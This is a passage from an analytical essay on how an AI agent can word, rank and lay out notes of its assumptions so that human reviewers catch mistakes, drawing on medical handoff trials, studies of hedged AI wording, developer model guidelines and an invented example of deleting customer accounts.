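Leaving out an open assumption breaks the standard, which requires the agent to look, ask or disclose however unlikely a mistake is. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with policies that weigh the value of a question against the burden of asking it. The strict standard makes sense for a single irreversible change to somebody's records, where asking takes little effort and the agent may badly misjudge the odds. It is less practical for a task with dozens of small choices, because a reviewer who has to read about all of them may stop reading carefully. A reasonable compromise is to apply the standard strictly to irreversible actions and let the agent leave out trivial assumptions about reversible ones, as long as it keeps them in a fuller record that the reviewer can open.

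### What developers tell their models

Developers face the same trade-off between asking and assuming when they write general rules for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells a model that is unsure of the user's intent to try to give an answer that works under several readings, or else a low-risk guess. The model should also state its assumptions and ask questions "as appropriate", but avoid trivial questions by assuming the user wants what a reasonable person would want. When it acts as an agent and the user's goals are unclear, it should be cautious and try to minimise irreversible harm.

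Under the rules, the model should be more ready to ask when an instruction seems to conflict with what the user wants, when the user may have made a mistake, or when it is unclear who wrote the instruction, and should then seek confirmation before any potentially costly action. OpenAI also warns against asking too often, because people who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to approving everything.

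The *Model Spec* includes an example close to the account case, in which a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Archiving makes a mistake easy to reverse, so the agent could safely act on some assumptions and disclose them, when it would otherwise have to ask first. Suspending the 4,180 accounts for a month before deleting them would have the same advantage.

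Another example shows how easily a model can mislabel an assumption. A user asks for a business trip to London, and the recommended reply lists what the assistant will book before it books anything. The reply labels only the preference for non-stop flights as an assumption, but it also includes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, neither of which is in the user's request. The assistant asks for corrections, but the budget looks like something the user had already decided, and a mistake there would probably matter more than one about non-stop flights.

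These passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The rules describe a goal, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models do not yet follow them perfectly.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. It rules out some actions entirely, but most of it explains what Claude should weigh in reaching an overall decision. Judgement is useful in situations that no rule anticipated, but reviewers can't easily predict which gaps it will lead a model to raise. OpenAI's "as appropriate" has the same drawback. A team that wants consistent notes will have to set its own thresholds for disclosure.

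### Why the agent's sense of importance is a poor filter

Research on handoffs gives good reason to avoid the simplest threshold, which is to tell the agent to disclose its important assumptions. In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) interviewed first-year doctors at a children's hospital in Chicago after they had handed over their patients. The outgoing doctors predicted what the incoming doctors would list as the important information about each patient, and why it mattered. The incoming doctors then gave their own lists. Both could consult the written handoff while they answered.

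In this study, the most important point in a patient handoff failed to get across 60% of the time. The doctors also disagreed about the reasons for 60% of the items, yet both sides rated the handoffs highly. Conditions were better than in many hospitals. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), the doctors met in a room set aside for handoffs, and more experienced physicians supervised them.

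The study was small, with 52 interviews about 72 patients. An incoming doctor might also have heard a point but thought something else mattered more. That would still be a problem for anyone choosing what to disclose, because two doctors with similar training would have disagreed about what was important after discussing the same patient.

Chang and colleagues suggest that speakers judge a message from their own point of view and overestimate how much the listener has understood. An agent may not share this bias, but it has a related problem because it judges the importance of an assumption from the same information that led it to make the assumption. If the 12-month rule seemed obvious when the agent wrote the query, it will probably seem too obvious to mention in the note. The reviewer's knowledge of the invoice customers would expose the mistake, but the agent lacks that knowledge.

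So it is better to ask the agent narrower questions, such as what would happen if the assumption were false, whether anyone could reverse the damage, and who would know whether it is true. The team can answer some of these in advance, because it knows better than the agent what a lost customer costs and what each reviewer is likely to know.

### Borrowing severity and contingency from I-PASS

Two of the five parts of I-PASS, the handoff format behind the nine-hospital results, are useful for choosing which assumptions to disclose. One is illness severity, which the incoming doctor uses to see which patient needs attention first. In an assumption note, severity should depend on how much damage a false assumption would do, not on how difficult the agent found the task. The definition of "inactive" was easy to apply, but the company could lose 212 customers if it is wrong.

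Contingency plans become instructions of the form "if this is false, do that". In the example, the agent might write, "If some customers buy without logging in, take them off the list before I delete anything." Some evidence suggests that people take in this kind of information better. Chang and colleagues found that 69% of advice about what might happen got across, along with 65% of tasks to do, but only 38% of plain facts. The study did not assign the same information to different formats at random, so the facts may have been harder to convey, but the difference is large enough that the format is worth trying.

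Writing down what the reviewer would do differently if an assumption were false also helps the agent decide whether to include that assumption in the note. If the agent can't name anything, the reviewer probably doesn't need to read about the assumption.

The remaining parts of I-PASS help less with selecting assumptions. The patient summary corresponds to an account of the agent's work, and the action list to the decisions the reviewer has to make. In focus groups held by Heilman, Flanigan and colleagues (2016) for *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs*, emergency staff said the action list helped the incoming team understand its role, such as watching a patient, following up test results or starting from scratch. An agent's reviewer similarly needs to know whether to approve a list, supply a fact or only watch for complaints. Synthesis by receiver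 happens after the agent has chosen what to include.

Doctors often omit contingencies unless prompted. In the Geneva simulation, Huber and colleagues found that 54% of handoffs included no contingencies. But an empty field is sometimes correct. The three senior doctors who decided what each report should contain included no contingency for three of the eight cases and no statement of severity for four. A template that requires an agent to fill every field may therefore produce padding.

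### Ranking the example

Severity alone is not enough to rank the open assumptions. An expensive mistake may be very unlikely, and the reviewer may have no way of recognising it. A simple score takes all of this into account:

expected saving = *p* × *c* × *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the assumption is wrong, *c* is the loss the company would avoid by correcting it in time, and *k* is the chance that this reviewer would recognise the mistake after reading the assumption. The table gives the score for each of the six open assumptions, with the manager as reviewer. All figures are invented.

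| Assumption | *p* | *c* | *k* | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inactive" means no login for 12 months | 40% | $20,000 | 50% | $4,000 |
| "Delete" means remove, not suspend | 15% | $8,000 | 90% | $1,080 |
| No law or contract requires the company to keep these accounts | 5% | $100,000 | 10% | $500 |
| Customers do not need advance notice | 10% | $5,000 | 60% | $300 |
| A shared account is active if any of its users has logged in | 5% | $2,000 | 50% | $50 |
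| The 12 months run back from today, not from the start of the month | 30% | $50 | 50% | $7.50 |

If reading and considering one item costs about $10 of the manager's time, the agent should disclose the first five and leave out the starting date. The date is more likely to be wrong than most of the others, but a mistake there would hardly matter.

The order depends partly on what the reviewer knows. Without *k*, the legal assumption would come second, at $5,000, well ahead of the meaning of "delete", at $1,200. It comes third because this manager probably wouldn't know whether it was wrong, which also suggests that the manager is the wrong person to ask about it. For a compliance officer, *k* might be 90% for the legal assumption, 80% for advance notice, 20% for the meaning of "delete" and 10% for "inactive". The legal assumption would then come first by a wide margin. Somebody in billing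 who knew about the invoice customers might have a 95% chance of spotting the wrong definition of "inactive", which would raise its expected saving from $4,000 to $7,600.

The agent's confidence can change the order just as much. If the agent puts the chance of a wrong definition at 2% instead of 40%, the expected saving falls to $200 and the definition drops to fourth place. A note with room for only three items would then leave out the one false assumption.

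| Assumption | Manager reviews | Compliance officer reviews | Manager reviews, overconfident agent | Same, with a 10% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "inactive" | $4,000 | $800 | $200 | $1,000 |
| Meaning of "delete" | $1,080 | $240 | $1,080 | $1,080 |
| No duty to keep accounts | $500 | $4,500 | $500 | $500 |
| No advance notice | $300 | $400 | $300 | $300 |

One way to limit the damage, shown in the last column, is for the team to set a minimum of 10% for the chance that the agent has misread the user's words, unless somebody has confirmed the reading. The definition of "inactive" then returns to second place. The 10% is a judgement, but it doesn't need to be precise, because the definition stays in the top three as long as *p* is above 3%. Nor is 10% especially cautious, given how often the coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested hit a wrong target when the instruction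 was vague.

The dollar amounts are much less reliable than they look, so a team could use rough bands such as low, medium and high instead. It makes sense to try a few different values and see which items stay near the top. An item that reaches the top under any plausible set of values should go in the note, where the reviewer will see it early.

The agent can use the same figures to decide whether to ask first. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the manager will read the note and restore any wrongly deleted accounts within 30 days. Disclosing the definition of "inactive" after the deletion would then save an expected $3,600, and asking beforehand would save another $400. If waiting for an answer would cost $200, the agent should ask. If the manager is on a long flight and waiting would mean missing the billing run, at a cost of $1,000, the agent can go ahead and disclose. Asking first about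 the meaning of "delete" would save only another $108, which does not justify a separate wait. But if the agent is already waiting for an answer about "inactive", it might as well ask about "delete" in the same message. If the company had no way to restore deleted accounts, a note sent after the deletion would save nothing. Asking first would then save the full $4,000, so the agent should wait for the manager to land despite the $1,000 cost.

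## Wording an assumption so that the reviewer still tests it

An agent can disclose the right assumption and still word it so that the reviewer sees no reason to check it. In the account example, the agent might write, "I verified that all 4,180 accounts are inactive." That is true under the agent's definition of "inactive," and the manager would probably approve the deletion.

Doctors run the same risk when they pass on a diagnosis. Diagnostic errors fell in the nine-hospital I-PASS study, but doctors can still pass a wrong diagnosis to the next team in a well-organised handoff. Kshatri (2026), in *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, describes diagnostic momentum, in which a provisional label gains acceptance as a patient moves through a hospital, even when the evidence for it stays incomplete.

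### A trial with a wrong diagnosis

Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, measured how much a stated diagnosis affects the next person to see the patient. In their main experiment, 156 medical students in Basel each played a doctor on call in an emergency department. The patient was a mannequin with a simulated heart attack, and an experienced physician spoke its lines from a script.

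When the student asked why he had come, the patient said he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and shortness of breath, and the doctor had told him to go to hospital urgently. The researchers randomly varied the reason the doctor had given. One group heard only that it was a medical emergency, another that it was a heart attack, and another that it was a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The rest of the script was identical. Students had four minutes, but those who had heard the wrong diagnosis got a fifth so that they had time to test it. A senior physician then called them away and asked what they thought was wrong.

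The researchers later repeated the experiment with 44 physicians, leaving out the group that heard the correct diagnosis. The last column of the table also includes participants who ordered a full electrocardiogram (ECG), a heart tracing that would probably have prevented harm even if their diagnosis was wrong.

| Participants | Diagnosis they heard | Correct diagnosis | Correct diagnosis or ECG |
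|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 48 of 52 (92%) | 51 of 52 (98%) |
| Students | Heart attack (correct) | 49 of 52 (94%) | 50 of 52 (96%) |
| Students | Pulmonary embolism (wrong) | 14 of 52 (27%) | 28 of 52 (54%) |
| Physicians | None | 20 of 21 (95%) | 21 of 21 (100%) |
| Physicians | Pulmonary embolism (wrong) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 21 of 23 (91%) |

The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it mentioned a heart attack as one possibility. Even so, 31 of the 52 students who heard the wrong diagnosis (60%) repeated it as their own, as did 6 of the 23 physicians (26%). The paper's abstract gives the physicians' figure as 19%, which is an error.

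Experience seems to help, but the physician figures are less certain. The trial stopped at 44 physicians, instead of the planned 80 or so, because an interim analysis had already shown a clear effect on diagnosis. Trials that stop early for this reason tend to exaggerate the effect. By a rough calculation, the true gap between the two groups of physicians could be from about 10 to 50 percentage points.

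#### Which questions they asked

Students who heard the wrong diagnosis asked a median of seven questions, the same as students who heard no diagnosis, although they had an extra minute. Typically only one of the seven tested for an embolism. Students who heard the correct diagnosis asked only five. Asking fewer questions did them no harm because the diagnosis was right, but they couldn't have known that when they stopped.

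Among the students who heard the wrong diagnosis, those who got the right answer were more likely to have asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread. In the script, the pain was pressing and ran to the left elbow and neck, which are typical signs of a heart attack. The students who got the right answer had asked no more questions than the others and knew no more about heart attacks. Students who knew these signs were typical were no more likely to ask about them.

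In the account example, the manager may know that some customers pay by invoice and never log in, but a note that describes the accounts as inactive wouldn't remind the manager of those customers.

The trial covered one disease and one plausible wrong diagnosis, in a simulator at a single centre. A reviewer might trust a family doctor more than an AI agent. But people seem to stop doubting when an AI system offers an answer. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost eliminated participants' willingness to withhold judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying participants for accuracy helped a little, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI advice.

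### A handoff trial that found no effect

A more recent trial suggests the opposite. In *The impact of the framing effect on performance* (Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan, 2025), 34 doctors in South Africa took over a simulated patient under anaesthesia. Two minutes in, the patient's oxygen level began to fall because a plug of mucus had blocked the breathing tube. The written handover told half of the doctors that the patient was previously healthy and the other half that the patient had poorly controlled asthma. The researchers expected the mention of asthma to make doctors suspect bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways, and so take longer to find the plug.

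The median time to the correct diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups. When the researchers asked afterwards for the leading diagnosis, 9 of the 17 doctors who had read about asthma named bronchospasm, as did 8 of the 17 who had not.

This is weak evidence against the Basel result. The simulation ended 240 seconds after the oxygen level began to fall, and the median time was also 240 seconds, so at least half of each group seem to have run out of time. Only 13 of the 34 doctors removed the blocked tube. The South African task was so hard that a misleading handover could hardly make the results worse, whereas in Basel almost everyone got the answer right without a misleading diagnosis, so the results could fall much further with one.

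The trial was also small, with 17 doctors in each group. It could reliably detect a difference in the share of doctors who named a given diagnosis only if that difference was about 40 percentage points or more. Meyer and colleagues found a 30-point difference among physicians, and this trial could easily have missed a difference of that size.

The two cues also differed in that "poorly controlled asthmatic" is a fact about the patient, from which the doctor still has to draw a conclusion, whereas "pulmonary embolism" is the conclusion. Facts are probably safer to pass on than conclusions, but these trials differ in too many ways to prove it, and 12 of the 17 doctors who had read about asthma felt misled afterwards, compared with 6 of the others.

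### Blame and what listeners remember

The tone of a handoff can also affect what the listener takes in. For *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024) played recorded handoffs to 169 residents and medical students at two American centres. Each person heard three handoffs, each in a randomly chosen biased or neutral version. The biased versions came from real handoffs about Black patients and contained a stereotype, blame or doubt about the patient's account. After each recording, participants answered a multiple-choice question about a clinical fact in it.

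When the handoff blamed the patient or her family, 77% answered correctly, compared with 93% for the neutral versions. Recall was about the same with stereotypes (89%, compared with 91% for neutral versions) and slightly higher with expressions of doubt (98%, compared with 93%). Across all three types, recall was 88% for the biased versions and 92% for the neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The result for blame remains statistically significant after correcting for testing three types, but the biased recordings were also 16 seconds longer on average and more colloquial, which may have made the facts harder to remember. Only 23% of those invited took part.

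An assumption note may point to the reviewer's own mistake. "You failed to define 'inactive'" could put a manager on the defensive, and the agent can convey the same information with "I took 'inactive' to mean no login for 12 months." This goes beyond the study's finding, because the listeners in the study were hearing about somebody else's mistakes.

Neutral wording can also remove too much. In one biased recording, a doctor says that a woman with diabetes halved her dose because she thought her blood sugar was low, but "never actually checked her blood glucose". The neutral version says only that she halved it after symptoms of low blood sugar. This removes the blame, but also the fact that nobody had measured her blood sugar, and a reviewer needs to know when an assumption hasn't been checked.

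### Confident and hedged wording from language models

Language models often fail to show how uncertain they are, and according to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), this can lead people to rely too heavily on wrong answers. More cautious wording helps only if people reject more of the wrong answers while still accepting the right ones.

Confident wording can make people less likely to report an error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to read one AI explanation each, about whether somebody's conduct in an illustrated scenario was acceptable. The researchers planted errors in most of the explanations and varied the tone with words such as "might" or "definitely". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These figures seem to include explanations without a planted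 error, so they aren't pure detection rates. The effect of confident wording remained after the researchers adjusted for the kind of error, but the small advantage of hedged over neutral wording could be chance. Tone made little difference to how much people said they trusted the model, so a reviewer may check less without feeling more trusting.

Evidence on whether hedging improves people's decisions is mixed. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 404 participants, in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people agree with the system less often and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. That is a reason to prefer the first person, though a significant result for only one wording doesn't prove that the two differ. Participants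 also still accepted some of the wrong answers.

Newer experiments are less encouraging. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in some settings but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

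Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong, and let them search the web. People checked less themselves when the answer came with an uncertainty score for each step of its reasoning, and they agreed with the answer more when uncertain words were highlighted. Neither display reliably improved accuracy. A score beside each assumption could therefore backfire if reviewers treat it as the result of a check.

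#### Doubt in the right place

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies the problem closest to that of an assumption note. In its task, a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI assistant tries to pick it from 24 similar ones, but the person can't see which piece the assistant picked. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 participants, who took the role of the person describing the piece and decided whether to accept each choice. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, an older model, and had chosen correctly only about 36% of the time.

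| What participants saw | Wrong choices accepted | Correct choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The same, with doubt expressed about roughly half of the wrong choices | 36% | 74% |
| The same, with doubt expressed when the model was uncertain | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

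The original messages often repeated the person's vague words, and participants who saw only these messages could not tell right choices from wrong ones. Similarly, an agent that reports deleting "the inactive accounts" repeats the manager's word without saying what it took "inactive" to mean. A precise description cut acceptance of wrong choices by 21 percentage points and barely reduced acceptance of correct ones.

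Expressions of doubt helped most when the researchers, who knew the answers, attached them only to wrong choices, which no real agent can do. When they were placed according to the model's own uncertainty, 31% were on correct choices. Participants also accepted slightly more of the wrong choices that carried no expression of doubt than they did with descriptions alone (62% versus 56%). That difference may be due to chance, or the doubt on some choices may have made the others look safe.

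Misplaced doubt would do more harm in a note whose assumptions are mostly correct. Suppose reviewers behave like these participants and see 100 assumptions, 10 of them wrong. With precise descriptions alone, they would challenge about 4 of the wrong assumptions and 19 of the correct ones. If the agent also expressed doubt whenever it felt uncertain, they would challenge about 5 wrong ones and 36 correct ones. The expressions of doubt would add 17 needless challenges and catch less than one extra error. These numbers are only an illustration, because the differences between the two conditions were not statistically significant and real reviewers would probably accept more assumptions if most of the work were right.

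A model's stated uncertainty can also be a poor guide when several interpretations fit. When Poelitz and colleagues replaced distinct pieces with lookalikes, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the model's stated uncertainty hardly changed. It tended to pick one lookalike without recognising that several fitted. An agent that settles on "no login for 12 months" may express just as much confidence.

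### A pattern for wording an assumption

These findings suggest that a note should give the reviewer something specific to disagree with and a way to find out. One pattern that does so has five parts:

- Assumed: what the agent treated as true, in terms precise enough for somebody to object.
- Seen: the evidence the agent looked at.
- Not seen: relevant evidence that it did not or could not look at.
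- Alternative: another plausible reading that would change the result.
- Check: the quickest step that could show the assumption to be wrong.

No trial has tested this pattern in handoffs. The case for it is inferred from experiments on diagnosis, puzzles and question answering, and some parts have better support than others.

Kshatri proposes similar wording, also untested, for handovers from the emergency department. Instead of "anxiety", for example, the doctor would report panic-like symptoms, add that the fast heartbeat persists, and say that nobody has fully ruled out a pulmonary embolism or an abnormal heart rhythm. Instead of "gastritis", the doctor would report stomach pain and say when to repeat the blood test for a heart attack.

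The part about unseen evidence is there because people are bad at noticing what is missing. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants reported an error in 69% of explanations that contained a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those that left out an important step. A manager who reads that the agent checked all the login dates is unlikely to notice that it never looked at payments.

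Naming an alternative to each assumption has a basis in software research. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) counts a choice as an implicit assumption only if at least one other choice would also satisfy the request and would make the program behave differently. Wu's tool asks a language model to list the assumptions in a piece of code and name a realistic alternative to each. The best open-source setup scored 0.66 out of 1 at identifying the same design decisions as a reference list, so agents will probably miss some assumptions. Wu did not test whether the alternatives help people catch errors.

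#### What makes a check useful

A useful check has to be able to come out differently if the assumption is wrong. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of being wrong after the check = odds before × P(result if wrong) / P(result if right)

As stated earlier, there is a 40% chance that the agent has the wrong definition of "inactive". Accounts on the list show no login for 12 months whether the definition is right or wrong, so the chance of a mistake stays at 40% no matter how many accounts the manager opens.

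Asking billing whether anybody on the list has paid recently is much more informative. Suppose billing would find such payments 90% of the time if the definition is wrong and 5% of the time if it is right. Finding payments would raise the chance that the definition is wrong from 40% to 92%, and finding none would lower it to about 7%.

The Basel students could have used the same test. Asking where the pain spread helped to distinguish a heart attack from an embolism, but asking about shortness of breath helped little because both can cause it.

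### Rewriting the example

Here is the wrong assumption as a reviewer might first see it:

> I verified that all 4,180 accounts are inactive and ready to delete.

The simplest improvement is to remove the confident wording and state the definition:

> I took "inactive" to mean no login for the past 12 months, and 4,180 accounts fit that definition.

Park and colleagues' results are a reason to drop "verified", although they tested words such as "clearly" and not "verified" itself. The puzzle experiment supports the precise definition, but its participants knew exactly which piece they wanted and could compare the description with it, while the manager may never have thought about what "inactive" means. The rewrite also replaces a conclusion with a fact about logins, which the two diagnosis trials suggest is safer.

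The agent can then say what it doubts and why:

> I took "inactive" to mean no login for the past 12 months, but I'm not sure that's what you meant. I checked the login dates of all 4,180 accounts. I can't see the billing system, so I don't know whether any of these customers still pay you.

Kim and colleagues provide the evidence for saying "I'm not sure" in the first person. The doubt applies only to the meaning of the word, since the agent has no reason to doubt the login dates. A model's confidence is a poor guide to where the errors are, so it seems better for the agent to express doubt where it could not see relevant evidence than where its confidence is low. Nobody has tested that rule, and giving a reason for the doubt may not add much. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty made no difference to how confident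 people were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI. In line with the findings of Wesevich and colleagues, the wording also avoids blaming the manager for the vague instruction, but it still includes the fact that nobody has checked the payments.

The full pattern adds an alternative and a check:

> I took "inactive" to mean no login in the past 12 months, but you may have meant customers who no longer buy anything. I checked login dates but can't see payments. Before you approve this, could you ask billing which of the 4,180 accounts have paid in the past 12 months?

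This change draws most on Meyer and colleagues. Their participants seldom tested the diagnosis they had heard, and the students who weren't misled by it tended to ask a few revealing questions. The note includes such a question, and the manager can use it without remembering the invoice customers, because billing would find all 212. But those students chose their own questions, and being given one may not work as well.

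The alternative an agent offers could also mislead the manager. If it is trivial, such as 13 months instead of 12, the manager may conclude that the agent has considered the matter carefully. Even a good alternative may stop the manager from thinking of others, such as customers who have a contract but haven't started using the service. So the check should, if possible, be able to reveal more than one kind of mistake.

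Length is another risk. In experiments led by Mark Steyvers, people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models, and longer explanations made them more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate (UC Irvine, 2025). The last version is almost 60 words long, which is reasonable for an assumption that could lose the company 212 customers. One sentence would be enough for the meaning of "delete": "I will remove these accounts, not suspend them."

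## Laying out the note: medium, fields, length and order

The manager in the account example still has to find the paragraph about "inactive" among the agent's other assumptions and its summary of the work. Whether the manager finds it depends partly on the note's medium, its headings, the number of items and their order. The evidence is best for order, and includes an experiment that counted the errors reviewers found. The evidence on headings is mixed, and there is little on length.

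### Written and spoken notes

Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental comparison of handover methods*, tested how well information survives repeated handoffs. Junior doctors handed over 12 simulated patients five times in succession. When they only talked, 2.5% of the information survived all five handoffs. When they also took notes, 85.5% survived, and when they passed on a printed sheet with all the information, 99% did.

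Most assumption notes go through only one or two handoffs, and the gap between the methods is smaller there. If each handoff keeps the same share *r* of the facts, five handoffs keep *r*⁵, which gives these values for a single handoff:

| Method | Kept after five handoffs | Implied share kept each time |
|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 2.5% | 48% |
| Speech with note-taking | 85.5% | 97% |
| Printed sheet | 99% | 99.8% |

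Speech alone still loses about half the facts each time, but taking notes is almost as good as having a printed sheet.

Agents usually report in writing, so details are more likely to be lost when people pass the information on. In the example, the manager has to ask somebody in billing about payments. If the manager phones and asks about "the inactive accounts", they may leave out the 12-month definition, and billing would then answer a different question. The agent can reduce this risk by writing out the full question and attaching the list, so that the manager can forward both unchanged.

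Bhabra and colleagues acknowledge that their scenario was artificial. They also measured only how many facts survived, and a printed sheet preserves wrong statements just as well as right ones. In the Basel experiment, a printed sheet would have carried the wrong diagnosis through all five handoffs.

Bhabra and colleagues point out that a printed sheet also has to be up to date. If the agent lists the accounts on Wednesday and the manager approves the list on Thursday, some customers may have logged in since. The note should give the time of the search, and the agent should repeat the search just before it deletes anything. It can safely drop accounts that have become active, but it shouldn't add new ones without asking, because the manager approved only the accounts on the list.

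An electronic form may have further advantages. *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* reports a handover error rate of 18.0% in a control period and 6.8% when staff used an electronic SBAR form with a built-in early warning score. Staff also wrote their reports in 2.1 minutes instead of 4.5 when they used the form. But the medium and the content changed together, and the two groups worked in different periods, so it is hard to know how much the electronic format contributed.

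### Headings

Two studies of ambulance crews seem to conflict on whether fixed headings help. In one, researchers recorded 20 handovers at emergency departments in Birmingham and London, and hospital staff accurately recalled 56.6% of the information they heard. The researchers then asked ten crews in Birmingham to use a format called DeMIST, which covers demographics, mechanism of injury or illness, injuries, signs and treatment. Staff accurately recalled 49.2% of what these crews told them.

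*ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department* (Bietke, Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result. The trial, COPTER-PED, introduced ISOBAR, a variant of SBAR, at a children's emergency department in Germany. Physicians recalled 16% more key facts at the end of the trial than at the start, and nurses about 10% more.

| | DeMIST | ISOBAR |
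|---|---|---|
| Handovers | 20 without the format, 10 with it | 107 in four phases |
| How crews learned the format | Researchers asked them to use it before they handed over | Posters and reminders over several months |
| Measure | Share of the information given that staff recalled | Number of key facts that staff recalled |
| Result | 56.6% without, 49.2% with | Physicians: 7.60 at the start, 8.85 at the end |

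Practice could explain some of the difference. The DeMIST crews were using an unfamiliar format, which the researchers thought might have distracted the hospital staff. The German crews had months to get used to ISOBAR and had already encountered it in an earlier trial at the same hospital's adult emergency department. The DeMIST study was also so small that the drop could be due to chance. Its baseline combined two hospitals, while the later figure came from one.

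The measures may matter even more. If the crews using DeMIST said more, staff could have recalled a smaller share of the information but more facts in total. For example, 56.6% of 20 facts is about 11, while 49.2% of 25 facts is about 12. Similarly, in the German trial, crews conveyed 22% more key facts by the end but physicians recalled only 16% more, so recall fell slightly as a share of what the crews conveyed. This comparison is rough, because at the start physicians recalled an average of 7.60 facts while crews conveyed only 6.70. The physicians must have learned some facts elsewhere, or the two counts used different lists.

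So the two studies may not conflict. The most likely explanation for the German result is that the headings reminded crews to mention more of what mattered, so staff heard more and remembered more. Handovers did not become clearly longer or shorter.

We can't attribute all of the improvement to the headings, though. Crews followed ISOBAR fully in only about half of the handovers, and staff recalled no more from those than from the rest. The trial's main measure, a score for how efficiently crews conveyed key information, rose from 8.43 to 8.84 when the posters and reminders appeared and fell to 8.52 when the researchers removed them. After the posters and reminders returned, it was 8.74, which was not clearly better than at the start. This rise and fall suggests the reminders had some effect, perhaps because they made people pay more attention to the handover as a whole.

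Headings can also improve the order of a handoff without making it more complete. *Intrahospital Handovers before and after the Implementation of ISBAR Communication* reports on observed handovers from intensive care nurses to ward nurses. After the intensive care nurses adopted ISBAR, their handovers were better ordered but covered no more of the 26 items on the study's checklist.

Coding agents usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of code changes that somebody reviews before it joins the main code. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that OpenAI Codex often used headers and lists in its pull request descriptions, while Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin used few. But differences between agents explained less than 1% of the variation in the length of reviewers' comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research linking the features of descriptions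 to how much reviewers engage and whether they accept the code. Neither engagement nor acceptance shows whether reviewers caught more errors, and the agents also differ in how much code they change.

A short message may not need headings. In one task that Zhao and colleagues used, a user asks an agent to deactivate Maria Gonzalez's account and says that she has no projects, but the record shows one. One agent stopped and gave the account's ID, the number of projects on record and the number the user had claimed. That is enough when there is only one discrepancy. Headings are more useful when a note covers several assumptions, and the best ones prompt the agent to include something it might otherwise omit, such as what it could not see or what it will do if it is wrong.

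### How many items to include

None of these studies compared how many reviewers caught the same wrong assumption in a short list and in a long one. The familiar limit of about seven items applies to what people can briefly hold in mind, so it doesn't determine how long a list should be when readers can look back at it.

The closest large study, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 software projects. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that a given file received any comment fell by about 8.7%. At that rate, going from 5 files to 15 would cut the odds by about 60%.

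Comments are only a rough sign of attention, however, and files that received more of them were no less likely to need bug fixes later. Bugs were more common in pull requests with either fewer or more than about ten files. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may not give reviewers enough context. A one-line assumption note could have the same problem.

Evidence from handoffs doesn't show that shorter is better either. In the Geneva simulation, Huber and colleagues found that longer handoffs tended to contain a higher proportion of relevant information, though the link was weaker without two extreme cases. *Impact of Structured Rounding Tools on Time Allocation During Multidisciplinary Rounds* (Abraham, 2016) found that longer discussions in an intensive care unit had more communication breakdowns, meaning missing, wrong or irrelevant information, but complicated patients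 could cause both.

Abraham's figures also need correcting. The paper reports that each extra two minutes of discussion added 1.04 breakdowns with one form and 0.018 with another, but these are the totals that its regression equations predict for a two-minute discussion. The increases from those equations are about 0.46 and 0.16, so the difference between the forms is much smaller than the published figures suggest.

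Repetition is a separate problem from length. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish clinicians who have too many alerts to sort through from those who stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. A shorter note could help an overloaded manager, but not one who sees the same three assumptions every week.

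#### Counting the attention an item takes

The ranking by expected saving, with $10 for the manager's reading time, justified disclosing five of the six open assumptions. But an extra item can also draw attention away from the others. A simple way to include this cost is:

gain from adding an item = *s* − *r* − *d* × *S*

Here *s* is the item's expected saving, *r* is the cost of reading it, and *S* is the total expected saving from the items already in the note. The share of *S* that the company loses because the manager pays less attention to those items is *d*. Adding the item is worthwhile only if *d* is below (*s* − *r*) / *S*. With the invented figures for the account example, the limits are:

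| Item added | *s* − *r* | *S* | Highest *d* at which it is worth adding |
|---|---|---|---|
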